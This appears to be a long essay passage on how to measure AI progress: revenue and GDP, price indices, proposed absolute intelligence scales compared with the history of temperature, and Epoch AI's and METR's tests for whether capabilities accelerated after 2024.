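The length of task an AI can complete is at best a proxy for useful work, and what people pay for AI is a more direct measure. Money has a true zero, and most people care more about it than about benchmark scores. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, prefers revenue to any benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Companies wouldn't keep paying more for AI if it weren't becoming more useful to them. Drastic change should also show up in economic data. The economist William Nordhaus once looked there for signs of an approaching singularity and concluded that it was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows twelve indicators that should eventually show a transformation of growth and productivity.

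### Revenue, tasks, productivity and GDP

On a ratio scale, questions about growth have definite answers, but whether growth is accelerating can depend on whether it is measured in absolute or percentage terms. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). That was up 45 percent from the previous quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*) and 1,127 percent from a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*). Together these figures imply that quarterly revenue rose by an average of about $3.4 billion in each of the first three quarters of that twelve-month period and by $5.2 billion in the last. Growth therefore sped up in dollars, but it slowed in percentage terms because revenue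 had roughly doubled each quarter, on average, before the last.

The relative growth rate of total revenue can rise even if no company's does. Todd finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a pace of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Over that period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company starts at $10 billion and triples every year, while another starts at $1 billion and grows tenfold every year. Over three years, their total goes from $11 billion to $40 billion, $190 billion and $1,270 billion, which is growth of 3.6-fold, 4.8-fold and 6.7-fold. The total grows faster each year because the faster-growing company makes up more of it.

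The trend has since weakened. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. The figure also depends on the accounting method. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the whole $100, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, writes that OpenAI's $50 billion would be about $70 billion by Anthropic's method. The accounting method affects growth rates too if the share of sales made through partners is changing.

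The value of the tasks AI has automated is harder to measure, because it depends on whose price one uses. Todd mentions one-hour coding tasks that an AI can do for $0.30 and a person for $30. A thousand of them are worth $300 at the AI's price and $30,000 at the person's. The higher figure assumes that customers would have paid people to do all of them, and many probably wouldn't have.

The effect on productivity depends on which stage of work one measures. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

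| Measure of output | Effect of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17-fold |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | up 180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | up 150% |
| Projects worked on | up 50% |
| Releases | up 30% |

In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps had risen, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The same tools therefore raised output seventeenfold, by 30 percent or not at all, depending on how output was measured.

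*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates AI production across the American economy from the electricity that data centres use and the performance and rental cost of their chips. The table compares its results with Todd's revenue figures and with approximate official figures for real GDP, the value of everything an economy produces, adjusted for inflation.

| Quantity | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
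|---|---|---|
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 220% | 370% |
| US spending on AI computing | 145% | 142% |
| US computing capacity for AI | 212% | 214% |
| US AI production, adjusted for quality | 2,290% | 2,271% |
| US real GDP | 2 to 3% | 2 to 3% |

Korinek and McKelvey add that American productivity statistics have barely moved. GDP does count the construction of data centres as investment, even before any AI in them does useful work. But *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out that only part of the value of AI hardware goes to the United States, since other countries make and assemble most of the chips and servers.

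### Which year's prices?

To calculate real growth, statisticians have to add up different goods, so they value them all at the same set of prices. The result depends on which year the prices come from. Suppose an economy produces only haircuts and computing. Computing becomes a thousand times cheaper, and people buy a thousand times as much of it.

| | Old year | New year |
|---|---|---|
| Haircuts | 90 at $10 | 90 at $10 |
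| Units of computing | 100 at $1 | 100,000 at $0.001 |
| Total output at old prices | $1,000 | $100,900 |
| Total output at new prices | $900.10 | $1,000 |

Output has grown 101-fold measured at old prices and 11 percent measured at new ones. The first figure counts all 100,000 units of computing at a dollar each, although people buy most of them only because they are nearly free. The second counts the original 100 units at ten cents in total, although people were willing to pay $100 for them. If people had wanted only ten times as much computing, the same technical advance would have raised output by 90 percent at old prices and 0.1 percent at new ones.

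American statisticians deal with this by chain-weighting. They compare each period only with the one before, calculate growth at both periods' prices, take the geometric mean of the two results, and multiply these steps together. In the example, a single step gives 10.6-fold growth. If the same change is spread evenly over three years and computing stays at a tenth of all spending, the chain gives 3.0-fold growth. Spread over ten years, it gives 2.1-fold growth. As the steps get smaller, the result approaches 1,000^0.1, or 2.0. The method therefore gives more growth for an abrupt change than for a gradual one with the same beginning and end.

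More frequent measurement would solve this problem, but a deeper one would remain, because the measured growth between two dates can depend on what happened in between. If an economy returns to the quantities and prices it started with, its real output should also return to its old level. Economists call this the circularity test, and *A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies* (2017) explains that practical chained indices fail it.

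### The price of light and the price of AI

Nordhaus showed in the 1990s how far price statistics can understate technological improvement. He used data on the efficiency of candles, oil lamps, gas lamps and electric bulbs to calculate the price of light itself. A thousand lumen-hours, roughly what a bright traditional bulb gives in an hour, cost about 40 cents in 1800 and about a tenth of a cent in 1992. A conventional price index for lighting rose three- to fivefold over the same period. It therefore overstated the change in the price of light by a factor of roughly 900 to 1,600, and statistics based on it would understate the growth in the quantity of light by the same factor. Conventional methods track the prices of candles, kerosene and electricity but miss most of the saving when people switch from one to another.

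AI prices have the same problem. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares two ways of tracking what developers charge for text and code. A matched-model index, which follows the price of each existing model, fell by 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. A hedonic index, which estimates the price of a fixed level of capability, fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. New models were much better than the ones they replaced but cost about as much, so the matched-model index missed most of the fall.

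Nordhaus could measure light in lumens, but capability has no such unit. Zhu's hedonic index instead uses distances on a capability scale inferred from benchmark scores using item response theory. To test the index, Zhu removed six benchmarks that models might have seen in training. The ranking of models hardly changed (correlation 0.998), but under one treatment of measurement error the yearly fall in price shrank from 59 to 32 percent. So correcting revenue for the quality of AI brings back the problem of measuring capability, which using money seemed to avoid.

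Tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of performance avoids the need for distances, because it requires only an ordering of models. Korinek and McKelvey use data of this kind and find that prices fall by 94 percent a year, after adjusting for the growing length of models' answers. But the rate depends on the level chosen. Zhu cites a study in which the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, so averaging across levels requires weights. The table shows what each price index would imply about real output if spending grew by 142 percent, Korinek and McKelvey's estimate for 2025.

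| Price index | Yearly fall in price | Implied growth in real output |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | 7% | 2.6-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic | 40% | 4.0-fold |
| Korinek and McKelvey, fixed levels of performance | 94% | about 40-fold |

The indices cover somewhat different periods and models, so they needn't agree. Korinek and McKelvey also acknowledge that better benchmark scores may not translate into economic value. They calculate that American GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if the gains in quality had passed directly into final output, and they treat this as an upper bound.

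### Can GDP explode when new goods keep appearing?

Suppose statisticians measured every price and quantity perfectly. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that real GDP could still grow slowly while technology exploded. Leaving aside saving, government and trade, real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of individual goods, weighted by their shares of spending:

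g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + …

Here gᵢ is the growth rate of good i and σᵢ is its share of spending. If an economy produces only food, and food production grows 5 percent a year, GDP grows 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and performances grow 1 percent a year. People have more food than they can enjoy, so they spend an increasing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1 percent. Everyone is better off than they would have been without the invention, but GDP is lower. If the quartets later disappear, GDP falls further, although people still have as much food as they would have had if quartets had never been invented.

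In a more extreme example, productivity explodes for every good, each at its own date. Goods form an endless numbered series, and the cost of making good n falls steadily to zero at date n, so the amount people can make per dollar grows hyperbolically until then. But there is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy a single good, so people spend their money on goods that aren't free yet. Output of a good that is about to become free grows extremely fast, but the good accounts for almost no spending. Trammell chooses the preferences so that a good's share of spending times its growth rate is the same for every good people buy, at every date. GDP then grows at a constant rate of 4 per unit of time, or 4 percent a year if the unit is a century. Trammell compares this to books, where anyone can have unlimited free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* but readers spend their money on new books.

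These results depend on people changing how they divide their spending as they get richer. The rich, for example, spend a smaller share of their income on food than the poor do. If everyone had the same tastes and, at given prices, divided their spending the same way whatever their income, GDP would not have these problems.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) calls it unlikely that errors in GDP statistics would be large and systematic enough to hide explosive growth, which it defines as 30 percent a year. That may be right, but Trammell's argument doesn't rely on errors such as being slow to include new products. Trammell takes the case for explosive GDP growth seriously, because robots that can do all work, including building more robots, could multiply very fast. If everything is automated, a natural central case is growth six or seven orders of magnitude faster than today's.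 Yet Trammell gives about even odds that GDP growth never exceeds ten times its current rate, since new goods or goods in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, could hold it back. Ordinary GDP growth would therefore be weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, and defining an AI takeoff by how fast output doubles has the same weakness.

### Equal ability, unequal output

Even if output had one true growth rate, it could differ greatly from the growth rate of ability. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap between commits and releases by human bottlenecks, since people still have to review code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither can easily make up for a shortage of the other. A simple version of their model, with one stage of work and equal weights, is

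Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where Y is final output, A is what the AI produces and H is human effort. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If H stays at 1 and A doubles every year, output changes as follows.

| Year | AI's contribution (A) | Final output (Y) | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1.21 | 21% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.25 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.26 | 0.5% |

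Output can never exceed 1.26, however good the AI gets at its part of the work. An economist who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that AI progress had nearly stopped.

Output can also overstate the growth of machine intelligence. Suppose that in year 3 the AI becomes just reliable enough to take over the human part of the work and does it at the same rate as its own, so that H also becomes 8. Output that year is then 8 instead of 1.26, even though the improvement in reliability may have been small. Korinek and McKelvey expect something similar on a larger scale. Earlier technologies mostly complemented human labour, which limited their effect on GDP, but AI may replace it, and growth that is now invisible in the statistics could then appear abruptly.

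Revenue also depends on competition. Todd thinks AI prices are probably below the value of the work because open models compete with paid ones. A free model as good as OpenAI's best would cut OpenAI's revenue even if OpenAI's models stayed just as capable. A small advantage can also bring in a great deal of money. Lewis observes that the best footballers' careers can be worth orders of magnitude more than those of other professionals, even though Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster or kick ten times harder than they did. If customers mostly buy the best model for a job, its maker may earn far more than a rival whose model is almost as good.

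Adoption can raise revenue even when models stay the same. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year had grown to 11,900 by the end of October 2026. Some of them were presumably paying for abilities the models had gained months earlier. A shortage of chips, on the other hand, can limit revenue. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized rate of 81-fold. Todd thought the company couldn't sustain that pace because it didn't have enough computing power to serve its customers.

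## Proposed absolute scales: universal intelligence and optimization power

IQ depends on a sample of people, the ECI on a set of benchmarks, and an Elo rating on a pool of opponents. A theory of intelligence might provide a scale that depends on none of these. Something similar happened with temperature, which had rival scales until thermodynamics provided one that didn't depend on any particular thermometer.

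### How temperature got its scale

NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the historian Hasok Chang's book of the same name, compares thermometers filled with three liquids. The thermometers agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, because those points define the scale, but disagree everywhere in between.

| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
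| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose a stove heats a pot so that the mercury thermometer rises 25 degrees every hour. Over the same four hours, the alcohol thermometer rises 22, 22, 26 and 30 degrees, and the water thermometer rises 5, 21, 31 and 43. The heating appears steady on the mercury thermometer but accelerates sharply on the water thermometer.

Finding out which liquid expands evenly requires already knowing the true temperatures. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to calculate them by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions, and mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated temperatures. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which John Dalton later disputed.

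In 1847 Victor Regnault set such theories aside and required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test, because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer showed 350 °C, mercury showed 360.5 °C in one kind of glass and 354 °C in another. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees. This made them the better instruments, but it didn't prove that air expands evenly, since all air thermometers could be uneven in the same way. A capability index passes a similar test if it shows the same trend after someone drops random benchmarks, but this doesn't prove that its scale is even, since the benchmarks could all be uneven in the same way.

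William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition of temperature that didn't depend on any particular substance. An ideal heat engine takes heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work and passes the rest to a cold body. Thermodynamics implies that every ideal engine between the same two bodies passes on the same fraction, whatever substance it uses. In 1854 Thomson defined the ratio of the two temperatures as the ratio of heat taken in to heat passed on. If the engine takes in 400 joules and passes on 300, the hot body's temperature is four thirds of the cold body's. Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson estimated how far real gases depart from an ideal gas. Machin, in *Evolution of temperature measurement*, dates the convergence of practical and thermodynamic scales to the late 1880s and early 1900s.

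Even in thermodynamics, one could choose between a quantity and its logarithm. In 1848 Thomson proposed a scale on which a unit of heat yields the same work for each degree it descends. In modern terms, that scale is the logarithm of the 1854 scale, and it puts absolute zero at minus infinity. Neither scale depends on the properties of a particular substance, but a temperature that doubles every hour on the 1854 scale rises by the same amount each hour on the 1848 scale. The 1854 scale had the advantage of agreeing closely with air thermometers.

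### Reward across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from a wide range of definitions by psychologists and conclude that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula makes this precise:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- **π** is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
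- **μ** is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

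For example, an environment might toss two fair coins each round and reward a correct guess of the number of heads. If the rewards in successive rounds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an agent that always guesses "one head" is right half the time, so its V is 1/2. If the coins are biased, a better agent notices and changes its guess. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

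The weights reward agents for preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, after 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although a polynomial that fits the same numbers continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

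The measure puts simple agents in a sensible order. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A program that merely keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, scores highest. It considers every computable environment and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward.

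### A ceiling below one

A universal intelligence score cannot exceed 1, because the total reward in each environment is at most 1 and the environments' weights add up to at most 1. An agent that scores 0.5 can therefore double its score at most once. Exponential growth in the score has to stop, and the yearly gains must eventually shrink towards zero, however capable the machine becomes.

The ceiling on scores is not evidence against an intelligence explosion. Suppose for simplicity that the ceiling is 1 and a machine halves its distance from it every year. Its scores are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375, so its gains shrink. But the reciprocal of the distance is 2, 4, 8 and 16, which is exponential growth. If the distance instead fell by the same amount each year, the reciprocal would approach infinity within a finite time.

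The weights also make the score insensitive to most of what people want from AI. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. If describing chess took 1,000 bits, a machine that went from novice to world champion at chess alone would raise its score by less than 10^(−301). A general learner would gain more because it would improve in many environments at once, but most of the gain would still come from the simplest ones.

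Universal intelligence also lacks a true zero. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because an agent has to understand its environments to avoid reward reliably. With suitably symmetric weights, an agent that acts at random scores 0.5. A rise from 0.55 to 0.60 is then 9 percent growth if measured from zero, but 100 percent if measured from the random agent's score.

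### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the reference machine that runs it. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. A 20-bit change hardly matters for an object that takes a billion bits to describe, but it multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million.

The choice of reference machine can determine whether measured progress accelerates. In this invented example, an agent improves in two groups of environments, which two reference machines weight differently.

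| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward in group A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10, 0.20 |
| Average reward in group B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20, 0.10 |
| Score with 90% of the weight on A | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.11, 0.19 |
| Score with 90% of the weight on B | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.19, 0.11 |

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be when the choice of machine is unrestricted. Suppose an environment gives no reward to any agent that starts with the same action as AIXI, and full reward to any agent that starts differently. Some choice of weights puts 99.9 percent on this environment. AIXI then scores at most 0.001,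 while any agent that starts with another action scores at least 0.999. For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, other weights bring its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

Leike and Hutter call the reference machines in their proofs unnatural, so the result doesn't show that every reasonable choice gives a different ranking. But nobody has managed to say which machines are natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried weighting machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation doesn't converge on any set of weights. One could require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. The comparison with temperature fails here because ideal engines give the same temperature scale whatever substance they use, while different reference machines can give different rankings.

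Giving every environment the same weight does not solve the problem, because "No Free Lunch" theorems show that every agent then does equally well on average. Hibbard (2008) proves such a result for a finite version of the measure, and shows that the original version needs a constraint on reference machines to be unbiased.

Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable, so any practical test of universal intelligence has to approximate it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a prototype that generates random programs as environments. They used it to compare learning agents much simpler than today's language models.

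### Counting how rare a result is

A second proposal ignores how a machine works and asks how small a target it hits. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and finds the share that are at least as good as the one achieved. Optimization power is

−log₂(share of outcomes at least as good).

Optimization power here measures results in bits, whereas Bostrom uses the term for the effort that goes into improving a system. A result that only one outcome in 1,024 matches or beats scores 10 bits, and a result that only one in 1,048,576 matches or beats scores 20. The second result has twice as many bits but is about a thousand times as rare. A machine that gains one bit a year therefore improves linearly when measured in bits but exponentially when measured by rarity.

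A good argument for counting in bits is that bits from independent problems add up. If a machine achieves 10 bits on each of two independent problems, the chance of doing as well on both at random is 1/1,024 times 1/1,024, so the pair is worth 20 bits. But the total measures the work done rather than the machine's ability. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of a machine that solves a puzzle with eight possible states. The machine gets 3 bits for one solution and 6 for two, though it is no better at puzzles the second time.

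The number of bits also depends on three inputs.

A score in bits of optimization depends on which outcomes are counted. Suppose a delivery program finds the best of 1,000 routes, which scores about 10 bits. If we also count a million absurd routes, the same result scores about 20 bits. The extra routes add about 10 bits to every score the program could plausibly get, so an improvement that doubled its score from 5 bits to 10 now raises it by only a third, from 15 to 20. Because counting more bad outcomes moves the zero point, bits of optimization form at best an interval scale.

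Optimization power depends on a measure over outcomes, because outcomes need not count equally and cannot be counted when they form a continuum. Suppose that the shares of outcomes at least as good as a machine's results are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in successive years. Its power is then 1, 2 and 3 bits, which is steady progress. Another measure might keep the outcomes in the same order but make the shares 1/2, 1/8 and 1/128. Its power would then be 1, 3 and 7 bits, which is accelerating progress. If any measure is acceptable, optimization power is only an ordinal scale. Yudkowsky's measure is meant to reflect how probable the outcomes would be without an optimizer, which is clear enough for a shuffled pack of cards but much less clear for a new computer chip. One commenter suggests using a simple reference machine to give simple outcomes more weight, but the result would then depend on the choice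 of reference machine, as it does for universal intelligence.

The score depends on which preferences a mind is assumed to have. If 30 coin tosses produce a random-looking sequence, a mind that wanted exactly that sequence achieved 30 bits. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky would credit a mind with a preference only if doing so shortens the total description of what happens. But even known preferences can limit the score. In another commenter's example, an AI wants only that a certain coin not come up heads on its next toss. It can score only about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then harnesses a star's energy to check that the coin is gone.

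A rare outcome can also be easy to produce. A third commenter compares two tasks that each produce ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two sequences qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can do it. The second task is to write a good song, which scores fewer bits because far more sequences would qualify. Yudkowsky replies that the first task seems easy because people see the solution at once, and that it would be harder for a blind search than the second. That's a fair defence of the definition, but it also means that the score doesn't match how impressive people find a result.

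Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than raw optimization power, so measuring it also requires measuring efficiency and breadth. He accepts that exact values can't be obtained for the vast majority of real problems.

### Learning efficiency and calculated difficulty

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights and averages over tasks, the formula is

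efficiency = generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution the training examples don't supply. Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Chollet expresses all three as shares of the information in the shortest adequate solution, so the units cancel.

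Once the tasks, the required level of skill and the reference machine are fixed, this efficiency has a true zero and "twice as efficient" has a meaning. But its measured growth rate depends on the estimate of the priors. Suppose the difficulty is 0.6, the priors are 0.2, and a new system needs 0.4 of experience where the old one needed 1.0. Efficiency doubles from 0.5 to 1.0. If both systems actually had priors of 0.8, because their developers had trained them on similar tasks, efficiency rises only from 0.33 to 0.50. Nobody knows the value of the priors for a model trained on much of the internet.

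Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles along with the theory. Each puzzle gives only a few examples, to limit experience, and relies on basic notions such as objects and counting, to limit the role of priors. But the usual score is the percentage of puzzles solved, which isn't a value of the formula and has the same floor and ceiling as any benchmark.

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo bases his measure on the difficulty of the questions. In his C-test, which Legg and Hutter describe as related to universal intelligence, test-takers continue sequences of letters. The difficulty of a sequence is the length in bits of a program that produces it plus the base-2 logarithm of the program's running time. Including the running time makes difficulty computable. It can therefore be calculated in bits before anyone takes the test, whereas item response theory infers difficulty from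 the test-takers' results.

Hernández-Orallo later proposed plotting a system's success rate against difficulty and using the area under the curve as its capability. A system that solves everything up to 12 bits and nothing beyond has a capability of 12, as does one that solves everything up to 8 bits and half of everything from 8 to 16.

With a fixed reference machine, this gives a number with a unit and a zero, but growth can still be measured in either the quantity or its logarithm. A search through all possible programs takes roughly twice as long for each extra bit of difficulty. A rise in capability from 12 to 13 bits is therefore growth of 8 percent in bits or 100 percent in search time, and both measures are meaningful. Changing the reference machine can also add bits to the difficulty of every sequence, which moves the zero.

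### What a theory would have to supply

None of these proposals gives a ratio scale free of arbitrary choices, and the ones that come closest in theory have rarely been used to measure current AI.

| Measure | What someone has to choose | Scale after those choices | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | reference machine | 0 to 1, but zero isn't an absence of intelligence | simple learning agents |
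| Optimization power | outcomes, measure, preferences | bits, with a zero that moves when the outcomes change | only for well-defined problems |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | tasks, level of skill, reference machine | ratio scale of learning efficiency | ARC-AGI scores, which don't use the formula |
| Calculated difficulty | reference machine, bits or search time | ratio scale for one kind of task | people on the C-test; a related method on language models |

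In a related 2025 study, a large team that included Hernández-Orallo rated the demands of tasks on 18 scales and used the ratings to build ability profiles of 15 language models. The profiles help predict which new tasks a model will manage. But written descriptions define the levels of each scale, so whether the steps between levels are equal depends on how the researchers worded the descriptions.

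Quite different kinds of early thermometers gave similar readings, an advantage that AI measurement lacks. According to NYU, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury in 1837 as −40.5 °C with an electrical thermometer, and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. Lewis observes that most materials expand almost evenly with temperature, so the early scales were distorted versions of each other, while measures of AI produce curves of altogether different shapes. AI also has few fixed points comparable to the freezing and boiling points of water.

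Lewis sees some grounds for hope because researchers can reset an AI model, test it repeatedly without tiring it, and remove parts of it to see what changes. The scaling laws for training loss are also fairly regular, and Lewis wonders whether effective compute might hint at something like the ideal heat engine. But effective compute depends on the training method chosen as the reference. Thomson's definition worked because it can be proved from thermodynamics that all ideal engines running between the same two temperatures are equally efficient. No one has proved anything similar about AI training methods.

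## One history on several metrics: did AI progress speed up after 2024?

No theory fixes a scale for machine intelligence, so researchers look for speed-ups on the metrics they have. Between 2024 and 2026 they reported two large ones. The best AI models from any developer began to improve faster in 2024, and Anthropic's models did so in late 2025.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew almost twice as fast over a two-year period as over the previous two years, with a 90 percent acceleration in April 2024. It also found a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizon, which it dated to October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and companies' growing use of reinforcement learning.

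The two breaks match less well than they seem to. If the ECI rose in proportion to the logarithm of the time horizon, both trends would speed up by the same percentage on the same date. Noise could explain the difference, since both trends are based on few models.

The size of the ECI break also depends on where the older trend starts. In Epoch AI's table of scores, GPT-4 Turbo led in April 2024 with 127.3 and Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025 with 154.0, a gain of 16.6 points a year. Starting from GLaM, a Google model that scored 109.0 in December 2021, the gain up to April 2024 was 7.9 points a year, so the rate of progress roughly doubled. Starting three months later from GPT-3.5, which scored 118.6, the earlier gain was only 4.2 points a year, so the rate quadrupled. Fitting a line through many models gives a steadier estimate than joining two of them, but the early scores are uncertain,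 and the plausible range for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI ran a more careful test on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of the 50 percent time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark. It fitted eight curves to each metric. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest were an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The other five were a line with at most one bend, two separate lines for reasoning models and other models, a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, and a power law.

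A flexible curve can fit old data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI compared the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between releases so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same for all four.

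On the first three metrics, the pair of separate lines forecast best overall. Reasoning models started higher than other models and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves also did well on individual metrics, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, the single straight line forecast best.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 shows no speed-up because models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so they might not show a speed-up even if one happened. The three metrics on which progress did speed up mostly measure programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

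This is a good test of which curve fits the data on a given scale, but it can't test the scale itself. Epoch AI measured forecast errors in points, so the comparison assumes that a one-point error means the same thing at every level.

### What the logarithm does to the time horizon

Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon before testing for acceleration, because this makes the trend approximately straight. In raw minutes, even steady exponential growth looks like acceleration. Suppose the horizon starts at 4 minutes and doubles every seven months. After one, two and three years it is 13, 43 and 141 minutes, so the yearly gains are 9, 30 and 98 minutes even though the doubling time never changes. An exponential would fit the raw minutes better than a straight line, so the test would find acceleration whether or not anything had happened in 2024.

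| Curve in the logarithm of the horizon | The same curve in minutes |
|---|---|
| straight line | exponential, with a constant doubling time |
| upward-bending quadratic | faster than exponential, with a shrinking doubling time |
| exponential | double exponential |
| hyperbola | infinite at a finite date, by an even steeper route |

The other three metrics come from item response models, so they too are logarithmic, rising with the logarithm of the odds of success on a given task. If WeirdML scores rise in a straight line, the odds of success rise exponentially, so charting the odds would show acceleration on all four metrics.

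Epoch AI therefore set a fairly strict test by asking whether progress was faster than exponential in minutes or in odds. Progress met this test on three metrics, which is better evidence of a real change than an upward curve in raw minutes would be. Still, the finding of no acceleration on WeirdML V2 depends on the same choice of scale as the finding of acceleration on the other three.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

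The evidence for the second speed-up comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

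The published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| METR's estimate | New AECI slope divided by the old one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| 95 percent interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR gives two possible reasons why the factor falls to 1.4 with other developers' models included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

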